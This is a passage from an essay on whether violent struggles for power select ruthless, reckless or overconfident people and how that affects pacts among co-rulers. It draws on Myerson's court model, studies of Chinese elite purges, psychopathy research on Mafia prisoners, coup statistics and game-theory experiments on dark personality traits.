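In a small ruling coalition, the worst member can matter more than the average one, because a single betrayal can change how all the members behave. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) describes how this can happen between a leader and the supporters at his court. Supporters back the leader because they expect him to reward them and expect the others to back him too. If he cheats one of them, the rest lose confidence in him at the same time, and his support collapses. Even a courtier's unexplained absence may alert the others that something is wrong.

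The collapse could be more dangerous among equals who each control some troops. Once a member has seen one colleague arrest another, he has a reason to act before he is arrested too, even if he is peaceful by temperament.

Suspicion might be enough even without a betrayal. In the right-hand column of the table, each member of a group of five faces about a 48 per cent chance that at least one of his four colleagues is extremely ruthless, and he may not know which one. A decent person who knew these odds might reasonably post extra guards or keep his plans to himself, and his colleagues could then mistake these precautions for a plot.

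A coalition of five can survive one ruthless member. The other four may recognize him and keep him away from the troops, or he may see that betraying them would ruin him. How often ruthless members lead to broken agreements depends on how well the members can watch one another and on whether ruthless people break their promises more often than others do.

### A contender needs people who trust him

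Hayek concentrates on the advantages of having no scruples. But a contender for power needs supporters to fight for him, and they want to be sure he will reward them afterwards. Myerson models this problem.

His ruler controls an island that yields a steady revenue. Challengers arrive at random intervals, and the ruler has to defeat each one in battle to stay in power. His chance of winning depends on how many captains fight for him and how many fight for his rival. A captain fights only if the income he expects after a victory, allowing for the chance of defeat, is worth the cost of fighting. After the battle, the ruler can do without his captains until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to keep the revenue for himself.

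In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year (if we take his unit of time to be a year), a challenger appears every five years on average, and a battle costs each captain 5. A leader with 30 captains who faces a rival with 30 must promise each of his own 2.5 a year, or 75 in total, which leaves him 15. If he keeps paying, his expected future income, discounted to the present, is worth 100 to him in peacetime. If he pays nobody, he keeps the full revenue until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. The captains can work this out, so they won't fight for him unless something would stop him from cheating.

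Myerson's solution is a court where the captains meet regularly, learn how the leader has treated each of them, and can depose him as soon as he cheats any of them, so he gains nothing by cheating. In the example, a leader with such a court can raise all 30 captains. A leader who deals with each captain separately can't credibly raise any captains against a rival who has more than about 12, and a leader whose court can withdraw support but can't depose him reaches his limit at about 16. Leaders therefore do better in a struggle for power if they accept a court that could overthrow them.

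Violent struggles for power seem to favour people whose allies expect them to keep their word. Myerson traces the idea to Xenophon, the ancient Greek writer who described how Cyrus the Great built the Persian Empire on a reputation for rewarding his captains generously after victory. Myerson writes that anyone expected to become an arbitrary tyrant "would be unable to recruit supporters for his original rise to ...". If AI systems replaced the captains, the struggle would no longer favour people with a reputation for keeping their word.

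The model does not cover temperament, however. Its leader is always selfish and pays his captains only because they would otherwise depose him. The struggle would weed out known cheats, but it might let through a cheat who hides it well. Allies have a better chance of finding him out in a long struggle. The narcissists in Paulhus's experiment lost their groups' goodwill within weeks, and guerrilla commanders may have years to get to know one another.

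The protection also covers only members of the court. A leader can cheat people his captains regard as outsiders without losing the captains' trust. A contender who is savage to outsiders but scrupulous with his friends therefore passes this filter easily. He would probably score high on several dark traits, yet be quite fit to share power with his friends.

The filter also stops working after the victory. Ivan the Terrible and Stalin terrorized their own courtiers, and Myerson explains that a tyrant can do this by spreading suspicion, which stops his courtiers from acting together. He treats these cases as exceptions in which early supporters had misjudged the man, but the exceptions may be fairly common if manipulative people are good at causing such misjudgements. Myerson's prediction fits the Soviet Union better after Stalin's death, when the party elite gained secure privileges. The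 political scientist Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, and with it the means to challenge him. On that view, a council of figureheads would not protect the captains.

Myerson also considers captains who share everything equally and have no chief. Each new partner then reduces the existing partners' shares, so they prefer to keep the group small. In the example, such an oligarchy would choose only 22 members when facing a monarch with 30 captains, and by the model's formula it would win about 39 per cent of its battles against him. Violent competition might therefore eliminate equal partnerships even if the partners have no flaws of character. Many survivors will have spent the struggle as a chief or a follower, with no practice in ruling as one of several equals.

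### Rulers who prefer weak colleagues

A ruler who has won can choose whom to keep. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators almost as a rule end up surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates, although they need good information to survive. The political scientist Gehlbach credits the same two economists' earlier paper, *Dictators and Their Viziers*, with the first formal model of the choice between loyalty and competence. A capable minister's good judgment makes him useful, but it also helps him tell when a plot against the ruler would succeed, so a mediocre minister is less dangerous as well as less useful.

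This preference can reinforce itself over time. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* (Egorov and Sonin 2026), repression makes the ruler less likely to fall but makes the consequences worse for him if he does, so he values loyalty even more. Eventually nobody around him can prevent a disastrous decision. Egorov and Sonin's examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivization. Rulers do sometimes want competence, but *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, which is about armies, argues that dictators prioritize a competent military only in narrow circumstances, such as when a radical movement threatens the whole elite. Otherwise a competent army has little reason to save the ruler, because it can often survive a change of regime.

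The most detailed historical case comes from China. In *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), Shih argues that an insecure leader can protect himself by surrounding himself with people too weak to replace him. According to a UC San Diego news article about the book, Shih was collecting biographical data on the Chinese elite when he noticed that one group of generals had escaped the purges of the Cultural Revolution, which removed thousands of officials and officers.

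In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Victor C. Shih* (2022), Shih explains why a dictator might prefer weak colleagues. In a one-party state everyone is officially on the same side, so a dictator can't tell how much support his colleagues have until they fight him, and by then it is too late. Promoting proven loyalists reduces the danger, but even a loyal lieutenant may seize power if he becomes strong enough. The safest colleagues are junior officials with few contacts, or senior ones who have made serious mistakes that the dictator could use against them.

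Shih contrasts this with the Communist leadership of the 1950s, which he calls a coalition of the strong. Its members had run separate guerrilla bases during the wars of the 1930s and 1940s, and each still had a network of loyal officials. Mao controlled them by playing them off against one another. After the Great Leap Forward failed and drew widespread criticism, he purged these well-connected men wholesale. He had wanted to keep some of the veterans, but in 1967 they openly attacked the Red Guard movement and lost their positions too.

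By the time Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, fell in 1971, the struggle for power had left a Politburo made up of very junior Red Guards and "mass representatives", a few veterans with little formal power, and men from the Fourth Front Army, whose leader had broken with Mao in the 1930s. None of them could challenge Mao even as his health and mind failed. We can infer little about how kind these survivors were from their weak positions. Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, owed her power almost entirely to him and took a leading part in persecuting his opponents.

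Weak colleagues also make it easier for a strong leader to take over later. In the 1980s, Deng Xiaoping and other veterans picked inexperienced technocrats such as Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao as successors and avoided the well-connected sons of revolutionary leaders. Shih argues that the technocrats never challenged the veterans but later could not resist Xi Jinping, one of the few sons of revolutionary leaders who had stayed in politics.

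Preferring weak colleagues leaves fewer dangerous people near the top, but it does so by ending the sharing of power. If nobody on a committee can remove its chairman, the committee is no longer a small ruling coalition. This preference may explain why some dictators die of natural causes, but it is little help in predicting how several people of roughly equal strength would get along.

### What psychologists have found in the Mafia

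Mafia members are the closest thing to members of violent political factions that psychologists have tested in any number. They work in armed groups that can't go to the police when a partner cheats them, and the groups have lasted for generations. If violence attracts and rewards people without a conscience, the Mafia should be full of them.

Schimmenti, Caprì and colleagues (2014), in *Mafia and psychopathy*, found that imprisoned Mafia members scored lower on psychopathy than other prisoners, the opposite of what they had predicted. They interviewed 30 men in a Palermo prison convicted of Mafia-related crimes and 39 other prisoners with no ties to organized crime. They rated each man on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a standard clinical measure that runs from 0 to 40, using his prison file and an interview of one to three hours. The Mafia members averaged 15.7 and the others 21.3,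 a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. No Mafia member reached 30, the usual American threshold for psychopathy, while four of the other prisoners did.

The gap was mostly in the checklist's factor 1, which covers manipulation, grandiosity and lack of feeling for others. Mafia members averaged 5.9 on it and the others 10.0. The abstract also describes Mafia members as lower on factor 2, which covers an impulsive and antisocial way of life, but the table shows no reliable difference (8.2 against 9.3). Mafia members scored clearly lower only on the lifestyle half of factor 2, which includes impulsiveness and irresponsibility.

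Schimmenti and colleagues describe Mafia members who worried about their children, wrote and telephoned home, and explained their crimes by saying that the boss had ordered them. Only three of the 30 Mafia members had a history of addiction, compared with 31 of the 39 other prisoners. The researchers suggest that Mafia families may avoid recruiting drug users because they would be unreliable. This fits Myerson's idea that people in a dangerous enterprise, even a murderous one, look for partners they can trust.

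The groups also differed in drug use, which complicates the result. In a Spanish prison sample, *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality* found higher checklist scores among heavier users of alcohol and drugs, so addiction may have raised the scores of the Palermo comparison group. Schimmenti and colleagues still found lower factor 1 scores in the Mafia after adjusting for addiction, but 69 men are too few to separate the effects of addiction and Mafia membership well. The checklist also counts promiscuity and many short marriages, which a strict code of conduct could suppress even in a callous man.

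Comparing Mafia members with other prisoners can also make them look less psychopathic than they are, because the other prisoners are criminals too. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* cites an average score of about 18 for men in German-speaking prisons, not far above the Mafia's 15.7. In *Between psychopathy and deviant socialization*, Carabellese, Carabellese and colleagues (2023) tested 48 men convicted of Mafia association and found that 27 per cent scored 25 or above, the European threshold. That is lower than the 39 per cent in the Spanish sample, but far above any estimate for the general population. Some of the excess over the general population arises because the checklist awards points for a criminal record.

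Other studies also fail to show that mafia members are unusually psychopathic. In *Women and men of mafia between traditional cultural contexts and new social roles*, Carabellese, La Tegola and colleagues (2021) tested 20 female and 21 male members and found no association between membership and either psychopathy or personality disorder, though the women scored higher than the men on factor 1. They attribute members' conduct to a deviant culture rather than to mental abnormality. In *The psychopathic dimension in women of mafia*, Carabellese, La Tegola and colleagues (2021) studied 20 convicted women who had inherited their roles from earlier bosses and carried on the business successfully, and found that few were psychopathic. The two groups of women may overlap, so the results should not be treated as fully independent.

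*Pathological risk-propensity typifies Mafia members' cognitive profile* (Salvato, Fiorina and colleagues, 2020) compared 50 imprisoned Mafia members with 50 other prisoners. Their average scores on a self-report questionnaire about psychopathic traits were nearly identical, at 273.2 for the Mafia members and 274.5 for the others. The groups differed in a computer game in which each click inflates a balloon and earns virtual money, but the player loses the round's earnings if the balloon bursts. Mafia members had 6.4 times the other prisoners' odds of taking extreme risks, defined by comparison with 50 men outside prison. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 30.5, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Risk-taking had no detectable link to any part of the psychopathy questionnaire.

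Salvato and colleagues think that belonging to the Mafia may have made these men reckless, because groups tend to take bigger risks than individuals and a "man of honour" must keep proving himself. They did not test the men before they joined, so the Mafia may instead have recruited men who were already reckless. The lower psychopathy scores in Palermo could also reflect either recruitment or the effect of growing up in a close and disciplined organisation.

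*Organized crime groups*, a systematic review of recruitment into organized crime, pooled four studies of psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder, including the one from Palermo. The central estimate was that people with these traits had about six times the odds of belonging to a criminal organization, but the interval ran from about one-fifth to more than 150 times the odds. The studies differed so much in whom they tested and whom they compared them with that their average means very little.

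These findings mostly concern ordinary members. Italy holds its most dangerous Mafia prisoners under a special regime that forbids research interviews, and Schimmenti and colleagues could not interview any bosses. They acknowledge that psychopathic traits may be more severe at higher ranks, or among people who never get caught. In 2023, Carabellese and colleagues tried to compare ranks by classing 26 men convicted only of Mafia association as "bosses" and 22 with additional convictions for violence as "soldiers". The two groups had similar total scores, but the soldiers scored higher on factor 1, at 7.9 against 5.8. This division is crude, because a man with no violent conviction could be a boss who leaves the killing to others or a bookkeeper.

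In the early 1980s, rival families in Sicily fought the second Mafia war and murdered women and children related to their enemies. The winners, led by Salvatore Riina, resemble a group that seizes a country much more than the prisoners in these studies do, since most of those prisoners took orders. Riina spent more than twenty years under the special regime and died in custody in 2017.

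## Are people who seize power unusually willing to take risks?

People who take big risks aren't always ruthless. The Mafia prisoners who took extreme risks in the balloon game scored no higher than other prisoners on psychopathy. Someone like that could wreck a bargain among co-rulers without being cruel, by attempting a coup that his colleagues thought too dangerous. People who take power by force probably accept more risk than average, mainly because cautious people seldom try it. The evidence that they keep taking such risks in office is weaker, and almost none of it concerns risks taken against their own colleagues.

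### Why winners include so many gamblers

Imagine 1,000 army officers who could each attempt a coup. All are equally good at running one, but 900 are cautious and 100 are reckless. One officer in 20 gets a good opening, with a 60 per cent chance of success, and the rest get a poor one, with a 20 per cent chance. Cautious officers act only on good openings, while reckless officers act on any opening.

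| | Cautious | Reckless | Reckless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officers | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Plotters | 45 | 100 | 69% |
| Winners | 27 | 22 | 45% |
| Losers | 18 | 78 | 81% |

Reckless officers make up a tenth of the group but nearly half of the winners, even though they fail 78 per cent of the time and cautious plotters only 40 per cent. They are overrepresented because they are more likely to try to seize power, but their higher failure rate makes them a smaller share of the winners than of the plotters. The result also depends on good openings being rare. If half of the officers had one, reckless officers would make up only about 13 per cent of the winners.

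*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) similarly shows that correctly forecasting an extreme event, such as a product becoming a huge hit, can be a sign of poor judgment. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, and so make more of the few that come true. Denrell and Fang derived this from a formal model and found it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. A forecaster who is wrong can try again next year, so a single hit may hide many misses. Failed plotters seldom get a second chance, so a winner's record may look perfect even if he is reckless.

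People who win by taking risks may wrongly credit their own judgment. If 1,000 people each took three even gambles, about 125 would win all three by luck alone. Each of them would remember three bold decisions that worked and hear little from the people who made the same decisions and lost. Luck also makes later success more likely. In a 2013 Harvard Business Review interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell points out that a firm that had a lucky year starts the next one with an advantage. Similarly, a plotter who takes the capital by luck gets the treasury and the army, which make his next victory easier, and he may put that victory down to talent. In *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2023) show that how much a success reveals about competence changes when past success raises the chance of future success.

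### The odds of a coup

The political scientists Powell and Thyne published a widely used dataset in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and still update it. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the ruler, and count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which draws on this work, lists 491 attempts since 1950, of which about half succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 per cent. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 41 per cent.

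Coups that plotters actually launch don't fail much more often than they succeed, though rebellions may. Some accounts of risk-taking rulers assume worse odds for coups. In a 2016 post about their book *Why Leaders Fight* on the Cambridge University Press blog, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis write that both coups and rebellions fail much more often than they succeed.

A success rate near one half also suggests that most plotters are fairly careful. In the example of the 1,000 officers, only 34 per cent of the attempts succeeded. If each type of officer kept the same chance of winning, half the attempts would succeed only if reckless officers made up about a quarter of the plotters. They would then be 12 per cent of the winners. With a success rate of 41 per cent, they would be about 28 per cent of the winners. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that no plotters would move without some assurance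 of success. People who considered a coup and decided against it leave no record, so the known attempts are those that looked promising to somebody. The odds also vary by country. Nine of 13 attempts succeeded in Haiti and none of 13 in Venezuela. An officer who knows his own army can judge his chances better than an outsider.

An even chance of success is still frightening if failure means death. Horowitz and Stam's 2012 draft of an article on leaders' backgrounds describes prison or death as the likely result of a failed rebellion, though the success rates don't show what happened to those who failed. Hitler and Hugo Chávez both went to prison after failed coups, in 1923 and 1992, and later gained power legally. Most people would refuse such a bet, so those who take it are probably more willing to take risks than average, unless they expected to be arrested anyway.

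### Former rebels in office

If people who seize power are unusually willing to take risks, they should also take more risks in office. Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, compared the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. The leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars were former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. Horowitz and Stam argue that rebellion attracts people who are willing to take risks, because it is much more likely to fail than to succeed.

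For each year of each leader's rule, they recorded whether his country started a militarized dispute, which includes threats of force as well as its use. They took into account the country's power, the leader's age, how autocratic the government was and whether other countries had recently challenged it. The 2012 draft put the chance of starting a dispute in a given year at about 11 per cent for leaders without a rebel past and 17 per cent for former rebels. The link between a rebel past and full-scale war was less reliable.

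Rebels may come to power in troubled times, when any ruler would face more disputes. To account for this, Horowitz and Stam adjusted for recent civil war, revolutionary government and whether leaders took office irregularly, for example through a coup. Former rebels still started more disputes. The strictest test covered only leaders who took over by the normal route after a predecessor died of natural causes, because nobody had chosen those leaders to fit the moment. In that group, leaders with military service but no combat experience still started more disputes. Almost no former rebels take office this way, so the test can't show whether the same is true of them.

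The data also can't show whether rebels were already bold or became bold by rebelling. The category of rebels is also broad, including Fidel Castro as well as Charles de Gaulle and many others who resisted an occupier in the Second World War.

In *Why Leaders Fight*, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis turned facts about leaders' lives into a risk score. Horowitz describes Saddam Hussein and Kaiser Wilhelm II as prone to start wars, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores ‘Why Leaders Fight’*. A leader's score affected whether a country went to war much more in autocracies than in democracies, because autocrats face fewer constraints. By the same reasoning, temperament might matter a great deal in a ruling group that nobody outside could restrain. However, the score summarizes a leader's biography and doesn't measure temperament directly.

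Revolutions are a harder case because they change the whole state along with its ruler. In *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, Colgan and Weeks (2014) argue that revolutions bring risk-tolerant leaders to power and often produce personalist dictatorships, in which no strong institution can restrain or punish the leader. Revolutions that ended in such dictatorships were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that ended in other kinds of government. This suggests that colleagues who can punish a bold leader restrain him. But the boldest leaders may be the ones who get rid of such colleagues, in which case temperament would explain both the dictatorship and the conflict.

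Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, try to separate the effect of a revolution from the effect of its new leader. They argue that a revolution creates uncertainty at home and abroad whoever takes power, and that the leader's administration has a separate effect. That second effect does not necessarily come from a willingness to take risks. Van Orden (2019), in *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, explains revolutionary leaders' gambles by identity and emotion, but supports this with only four case studies.

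### Overconfidence and narcissism

Experiments can show how different people act in the same crisis. In a 2006 study, Johnson and colleagues had people on networked computers play political leaders in a dispute. The men, though not the women, were overconfident about winning, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

Some of the players may have attacked just because they wanted to win a game. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) therefore gave 130 men at a Californian university three realistic crises to resolve as president of the United States: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. Each man chose between concession, negotiation and attack, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely his choice was to succeed. The more confident men chose more aggressive policies. The ratings measured confidence, not overconfidence,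 since nobody can know whether an imaginary policy would have worked. A man might also choose to attack for other reasons and then persuade himself that it would succeed.

*Dead Certain* also describes a 1978 study of people closer to real power. Etheredge examined senior State Department officials and their views on 49 foreign crises between 1898 and 1968. Officials who were more domineering towards subordinates and family members were more likely to favour the threat or use of force, and this trait predicted their preferences with more than 75 per cent accuracy. Because the officials judged the same crises, their circumstances can't easily explain the difference. But they were only giving opinions, and faced no consequences if the force they favoured would have failed.

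Harden (2022), in *On Narcissism and War*, argues that a leader's personality helps to explain why he ends a war or stays in it. Harden has also measured narcissism in US presidents from 1897 to 2008 and found that the more narcissistic ones were more inclined to start disputes with other great powers, and to do so without allies. Harden thinks they seek out high-status opponents to protect a grand image of themselves, while most leaders would prefer easier fights.

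All these presidents held the same office, which removes many of the differences between countries that make other studies of leaders hard to interpret. But only 19 people were president in those years, and they governed in very different circumstances. If their narcissism does explain their disputes, the finding is worrying for people who share power with a narcissist, because his most impressive rival may be one of them.

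### Which gamblers endanger a pact

Suppose two equally strong co-rulers share something worth 100. A fight would destroy 20 of it, and the winner would take the remaining 80. Each man can expect 40 on average from fighting, so if both go by the average, they will prefer an even split, which gives them 50 each. But if each believes he has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects 52 from a fight, and no division of 100 can give both men 52. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) makes this argument about states. Sides that judge their strength accurately can usually find a bargain that both prefer to fighting, but overconfidence can remove it.

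A calculating risk-taker knows his odds but accepts worse ones than other people would. In the same example, a man who judges by the average outcome would attack only if his chance of winning was above 62.5 per cent, whereas a risk-accepting man might attack at 50. His colleagues can still restrain him by dividing control of the troops so that nobody has more than, say, a 30 per cent chance, because he will see that the odds are bad and keep the agreement. He becomes dangerous when something, such as a new weapon or a colleague's illness, suddenly improves his odds, because he will attack while a cautious man would still wait.

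Guards and divided commands are less useful against an overconfident man, who may think he can beat them, and against an impulsive man, who may lash out after an insult without considering his chances. Impulsive people also tend to care less about the future, which weakens any agreement that depends on later rewards.

Violent struggles probably favour overconfidence more than impulsiveness. A plot needs weeks or months of secrecy, which an impulsive or unreliable person would struggle to maintain. The Palermo Mafia members fit this pattern, since they scored lower than other prisoners on impulsiveness and irresponsibility. Johnson and colleagues describe how overconfidence can help a contender, at least up to a point, by increasing ambition and persistence, bluffing opponents, and winning enough from risky opportunities to make up for occasional failures. Their evidence is a computer simulation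 of states at war, so it shows that overconfidence could be an advantage but not that it helped any real plotter.

A ruling group that came through a violent struggle may therefore contain few hotheads but several people who overestimate their chances. They would be quiet and disciplined, and their overconfidence would only show when one of them attacked.

### Do winners stop gambling?

A lieutenant with no prospects can risk a coup because he has little to lose, but a similar gamble would put much more at stake once he rules. Prospect theory, a standard psychological account of choice under risk, predicts that people usually become cautious when they are ahead and take chances to avoid a loss. If that holds for rulers, a secure co-ruler should be slow to attack his colleagues, however he gained power.

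Some evidence suggests they are, though Horowitz and Stam cite experiments in which frightening experiences made people less willing to take risks, and in most kinds of government, combat veterans were no more likely than other leaders to start disputes. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, by Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), compared more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. Leaders in general became more likely to start disputes as they aged, but in personalist regimes, where one man dominates, the relative risk of conflict fell as the leader got older. Perhaps such men calm down, but the reckless ones may also have lost power or died before they could grow old in office.

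Other evidence suggests that people who take risks keep taking them. In a 2012 draft, Horowitz and Stam found no relationship between how long a leader had been in office and how likely he was to start a dispute. They argue that experiences in early adulthood have a lasting effect on attitudes to risk. They also found that leaders who had won a rebellion before taking office were over 50 per cent more likely than comparable leaders to start a war, which fits the idea that winning teaches people that force works. For smaller disputes, though, leaders who had once lost a rebellion started disputes in 36 per cent of the recorded cases, compared with 24 per cent for those who had won one. That gap wasn't reliable after adjusting for other factors. Still, it is hard to explain if victory makes rulers bold, and easier to explain if bold people rebel in the first place and keep trying after they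 lose.

All of these studies count fights with other countries, and a ruler who starts a border clash mostly risks other people's lives. He may be willing to do that every few years but never dare to challenge a co-ruler who commands half the army. Similarly, Horowitz and Stam see no conflict with prospect theory because the wars leaders start in office are rarely the ones they fought on their way to power.

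Prospect theory also suggests that a long peace among co-rulers may not last. A co-ruler who feels secure has something to protect and may refuse a gamble for years, but he may take it if he learns that his colleagues are cutting his share or planning to remove him, because he then faces a loss. The danger is greater if losing office means prison or death. A cautious man might also strike, but a risk-accepting or overconfident one would do so on less evidence of a threat and at worse odds.

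## Do ruthless people keep agreements less well?

A co-ruler may break an agreement because he overrates his chances, or because he judges them realistically and doesn't mind hurting his colleagues. To learn whether ruthless people break agreements more often than others, researchers have to put both in the same position. That almost never happens in history, but psychologists and economists routinely do it with simple games, often played for money. In these games, people with dark traits are slightly more selfish than others, and the difference mostly shrinks when the other player can retaliate. Simple mathematics suggests that plain selfishness endangers a lasting pact less than some other kinds of ruthlessness do.

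### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

Suppose two co-rulers each command half of the palace guard and have agreed to leave it that way. Each can honour the agreement or secretly bribe the other's officers. If both honour it, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, they waste money and feel less safe, and each gets 1. If only one cheats, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating scores more whatever the other ruler does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both are worse off if both cheat than if both honour the agreement. Game theorists call this situation the prisoner's dilemma, and they call honouring the agreement "cooperating" and cheating "defecting".

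Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, pooled 770 studies of the prisoner's dilemma and five other games, with 3,523 results on 51 personality traits. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the share he is given. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the Trust Game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. The other two games are group versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which players pay into a common pot or take from one. Thielmann and colleagues call these two and the prisoner's dilemma "social dilemmas".

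The correlations between traits and generous or cooperative behaviour ranged from −0.18 for sadism to 0.26 for social value orientation, a measure of how much weight people give other people's gains relative to their own. The table lists Honesty-Humility and the dark traits. A dash means there were too few studies.

| Trait | All games | Dictator Game | Ultimatum Game, making the offer | Trust Game, returning money | Social dilemmas |
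|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Narcissism | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.11 | – | −0.07 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.16 |
| Psychopathy | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Sadism | −0.18 | – | – | – | −0.04 |

These relationships are weak. With a correlation of −0.16, the more psychopathic of two randomly chosen people will be the more selfish one about 55 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of people cooperate in some game, we should expect about 47 per cent of those two standard deviations above average on psychopathy to cooperate. That difference is real, but about 40 per cent of players would still defect if ordinary people replaced the ruthless ones. The correlations also vary a good deal between studies. For psychopathy, Thielmann and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a new study could be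 anywhere from −0.35 to 0.02.

Machiavellians gave away less than other people in the Dictator Game, where the recipient is powerless, but made nearly the same offers as everyone else in the Ultimatum Game, where the recipient can reject an unfair offer. Psychopathy followed the same pattern. This fits the idea that ruthless members of a ruling group are more careful with colleagues who can retaliate. Narcissists seem to be an exception, since they made lower offers even when the other player could punish them, though this result comes from only five samples.

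Thielmann and colleagues divided prisoner's dilemmas and common-pot games by how strongly the players' interests conflicted. Honesty-Humility made the most difference when the temptation to defect was strong, whereas Machiavellianism and competitiveness made the most difference when it was weak, because people high in Machiavellianism or competitiveness defected more than others even when they had little to gain. Most people would therefore keep an agreement that left them little to gain by cheating, but a Machiavellian might still break it.

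### Dark traits with and without real money

Thielmann and colleagues found that using real money made no difference to the results for almost all traits. The dark triad was an exception, as its correlations with selfishness were stronger when players only imagined the money. One explanation is that people who want to look good deny having dark traits and say they would be generous, but some of them stop being generous when the money is real. If so, the questionnaires predict behaviour less well than the games with imagined money suggest.

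Hilbig and Thielmann (2025), in *Toward a (more) parsimonious account of the link between 'dark' personality*, ran ten studies covering eight games, with a target of 1,000 people in each. They measured the four dark tetrad traits and D, the general dark factor. People with higher D scores made the selfish or hostile choice more often in every game. On average, the odds of the cooperative choice fell by more than half with each extra standard deviation of D (an odds ratio of 0.46). If 60 per cent of average scorers cooperated, about 41 per cent of people one standard deviation higher would. Once Hilbig and Thielmann accounted for D, the separate dark traits predicted almost nothing more. This supports the view that narcissists, Machiavellians and psychopaths are bad partners for the same reason.

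All the games were hypothetical, and the players came from a website where people test their own dark traits, so the true effect is probably smaller. The pattern across games is more informative than the size of the effect. People with high D scores defected more often even in the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating and the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. In another game, players could reduce the payoff of someone who had treated them unfairly without changing their own, and people with high D scores did so more often. The general dark tendency seems to include suspicion and vindictiveness as well as greed. Hilbig and Thielmann also warn that the dark tetrad results showed the most publication bias of any trait in the 2020 meta-analysis. Publication bias arises when researchers publish striking results more readily than dull ones, which makes the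 published average overstate the truth.

In *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, Popov and Thielmann (2024) tested which situations bring out which traits. They measured 21 traits in a German online panel and then, three to ten weeks later, gave each person one role in one game, with real stakes of 2 to 5 euros. Trust in other people predicted how much players sent to a partner who might keep it, and how much they paid into a common pot. Concern for others predicted the amount sent to the partner but not the amount paid into the pot. Self-control and related traits did not predict behaviour in any of the games. Even when a trait predicted behaviour, it accounted for less than 2 per cent of the differences between players. Popov and Thielmann had expected each group of traits to matter most in particular situations, and they describe the support for this theory as mixed.

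In most of these games, the players make no promises, so someone who defects is being selfish but not breaking a promise. Dishonesty is closer to what would worry a co-ruler. Dickinson, an economist, studied the dark tetrad using three tasks and over 2,400 people. He found that people high in these traits were less generous, more likely to be dishonest and more willing to make immoral choices.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

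Co-rulers face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, so one who cheats today can expect his colleague to cheat him tomorrow. How much this threat worries him depends on his discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much he values the next round compared with the present one.

Suppose that both men follow a simple rule, which game theorists call "grim trigger": cooperate until the other man defects, then defect for ever. If a player always cooperates, he gets 3 every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). If he cheats now, he gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

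3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what he gains by cheating once, and the denominator is what he loses when they go from him cheating alone to both cheating. If each man values the next round at least half as much as the present one, neither gains by cheating first.

By this calculation, a man who cares only about his own gain will keep the pact if he is patient enough, even if he dislikes the other men and would feel no guilt about breaking it. Callousness alone is therefore weak grounds for calling someone unfit to share power.

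### A man who has to be ahead

The calculation changes for people with rank concern, who care about being ahead of others as well as about how much they have. Suppose a player values his own payoff minus *k* times his colleague's. If *k* = 0, he is simply selfish. If *k* = 0.5, he would give up as much as half a point to take one point away from his colleague. If *k* is negative, he is glad when his colleague does well.

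Mutual cooperation is now worth 3 − 3*k* to him, and mutual defection is worth 1 − *k*. Cheating a cooperator is still worth 5, because the victim gets nothing. With these values, the same fraction gives a threshold of (2 + 3*k*)/(4 + *k*).

| Weight on the other man's payoff | Both cooperate | He cheats a cooperator | Both defect | Lowest discount factor that keeps the pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
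| *k* = −0.5 (some goodwill) | 4.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| *k* = 0 (plain selfishness) | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| *k* = 0.5 (moderate rank concern) | 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
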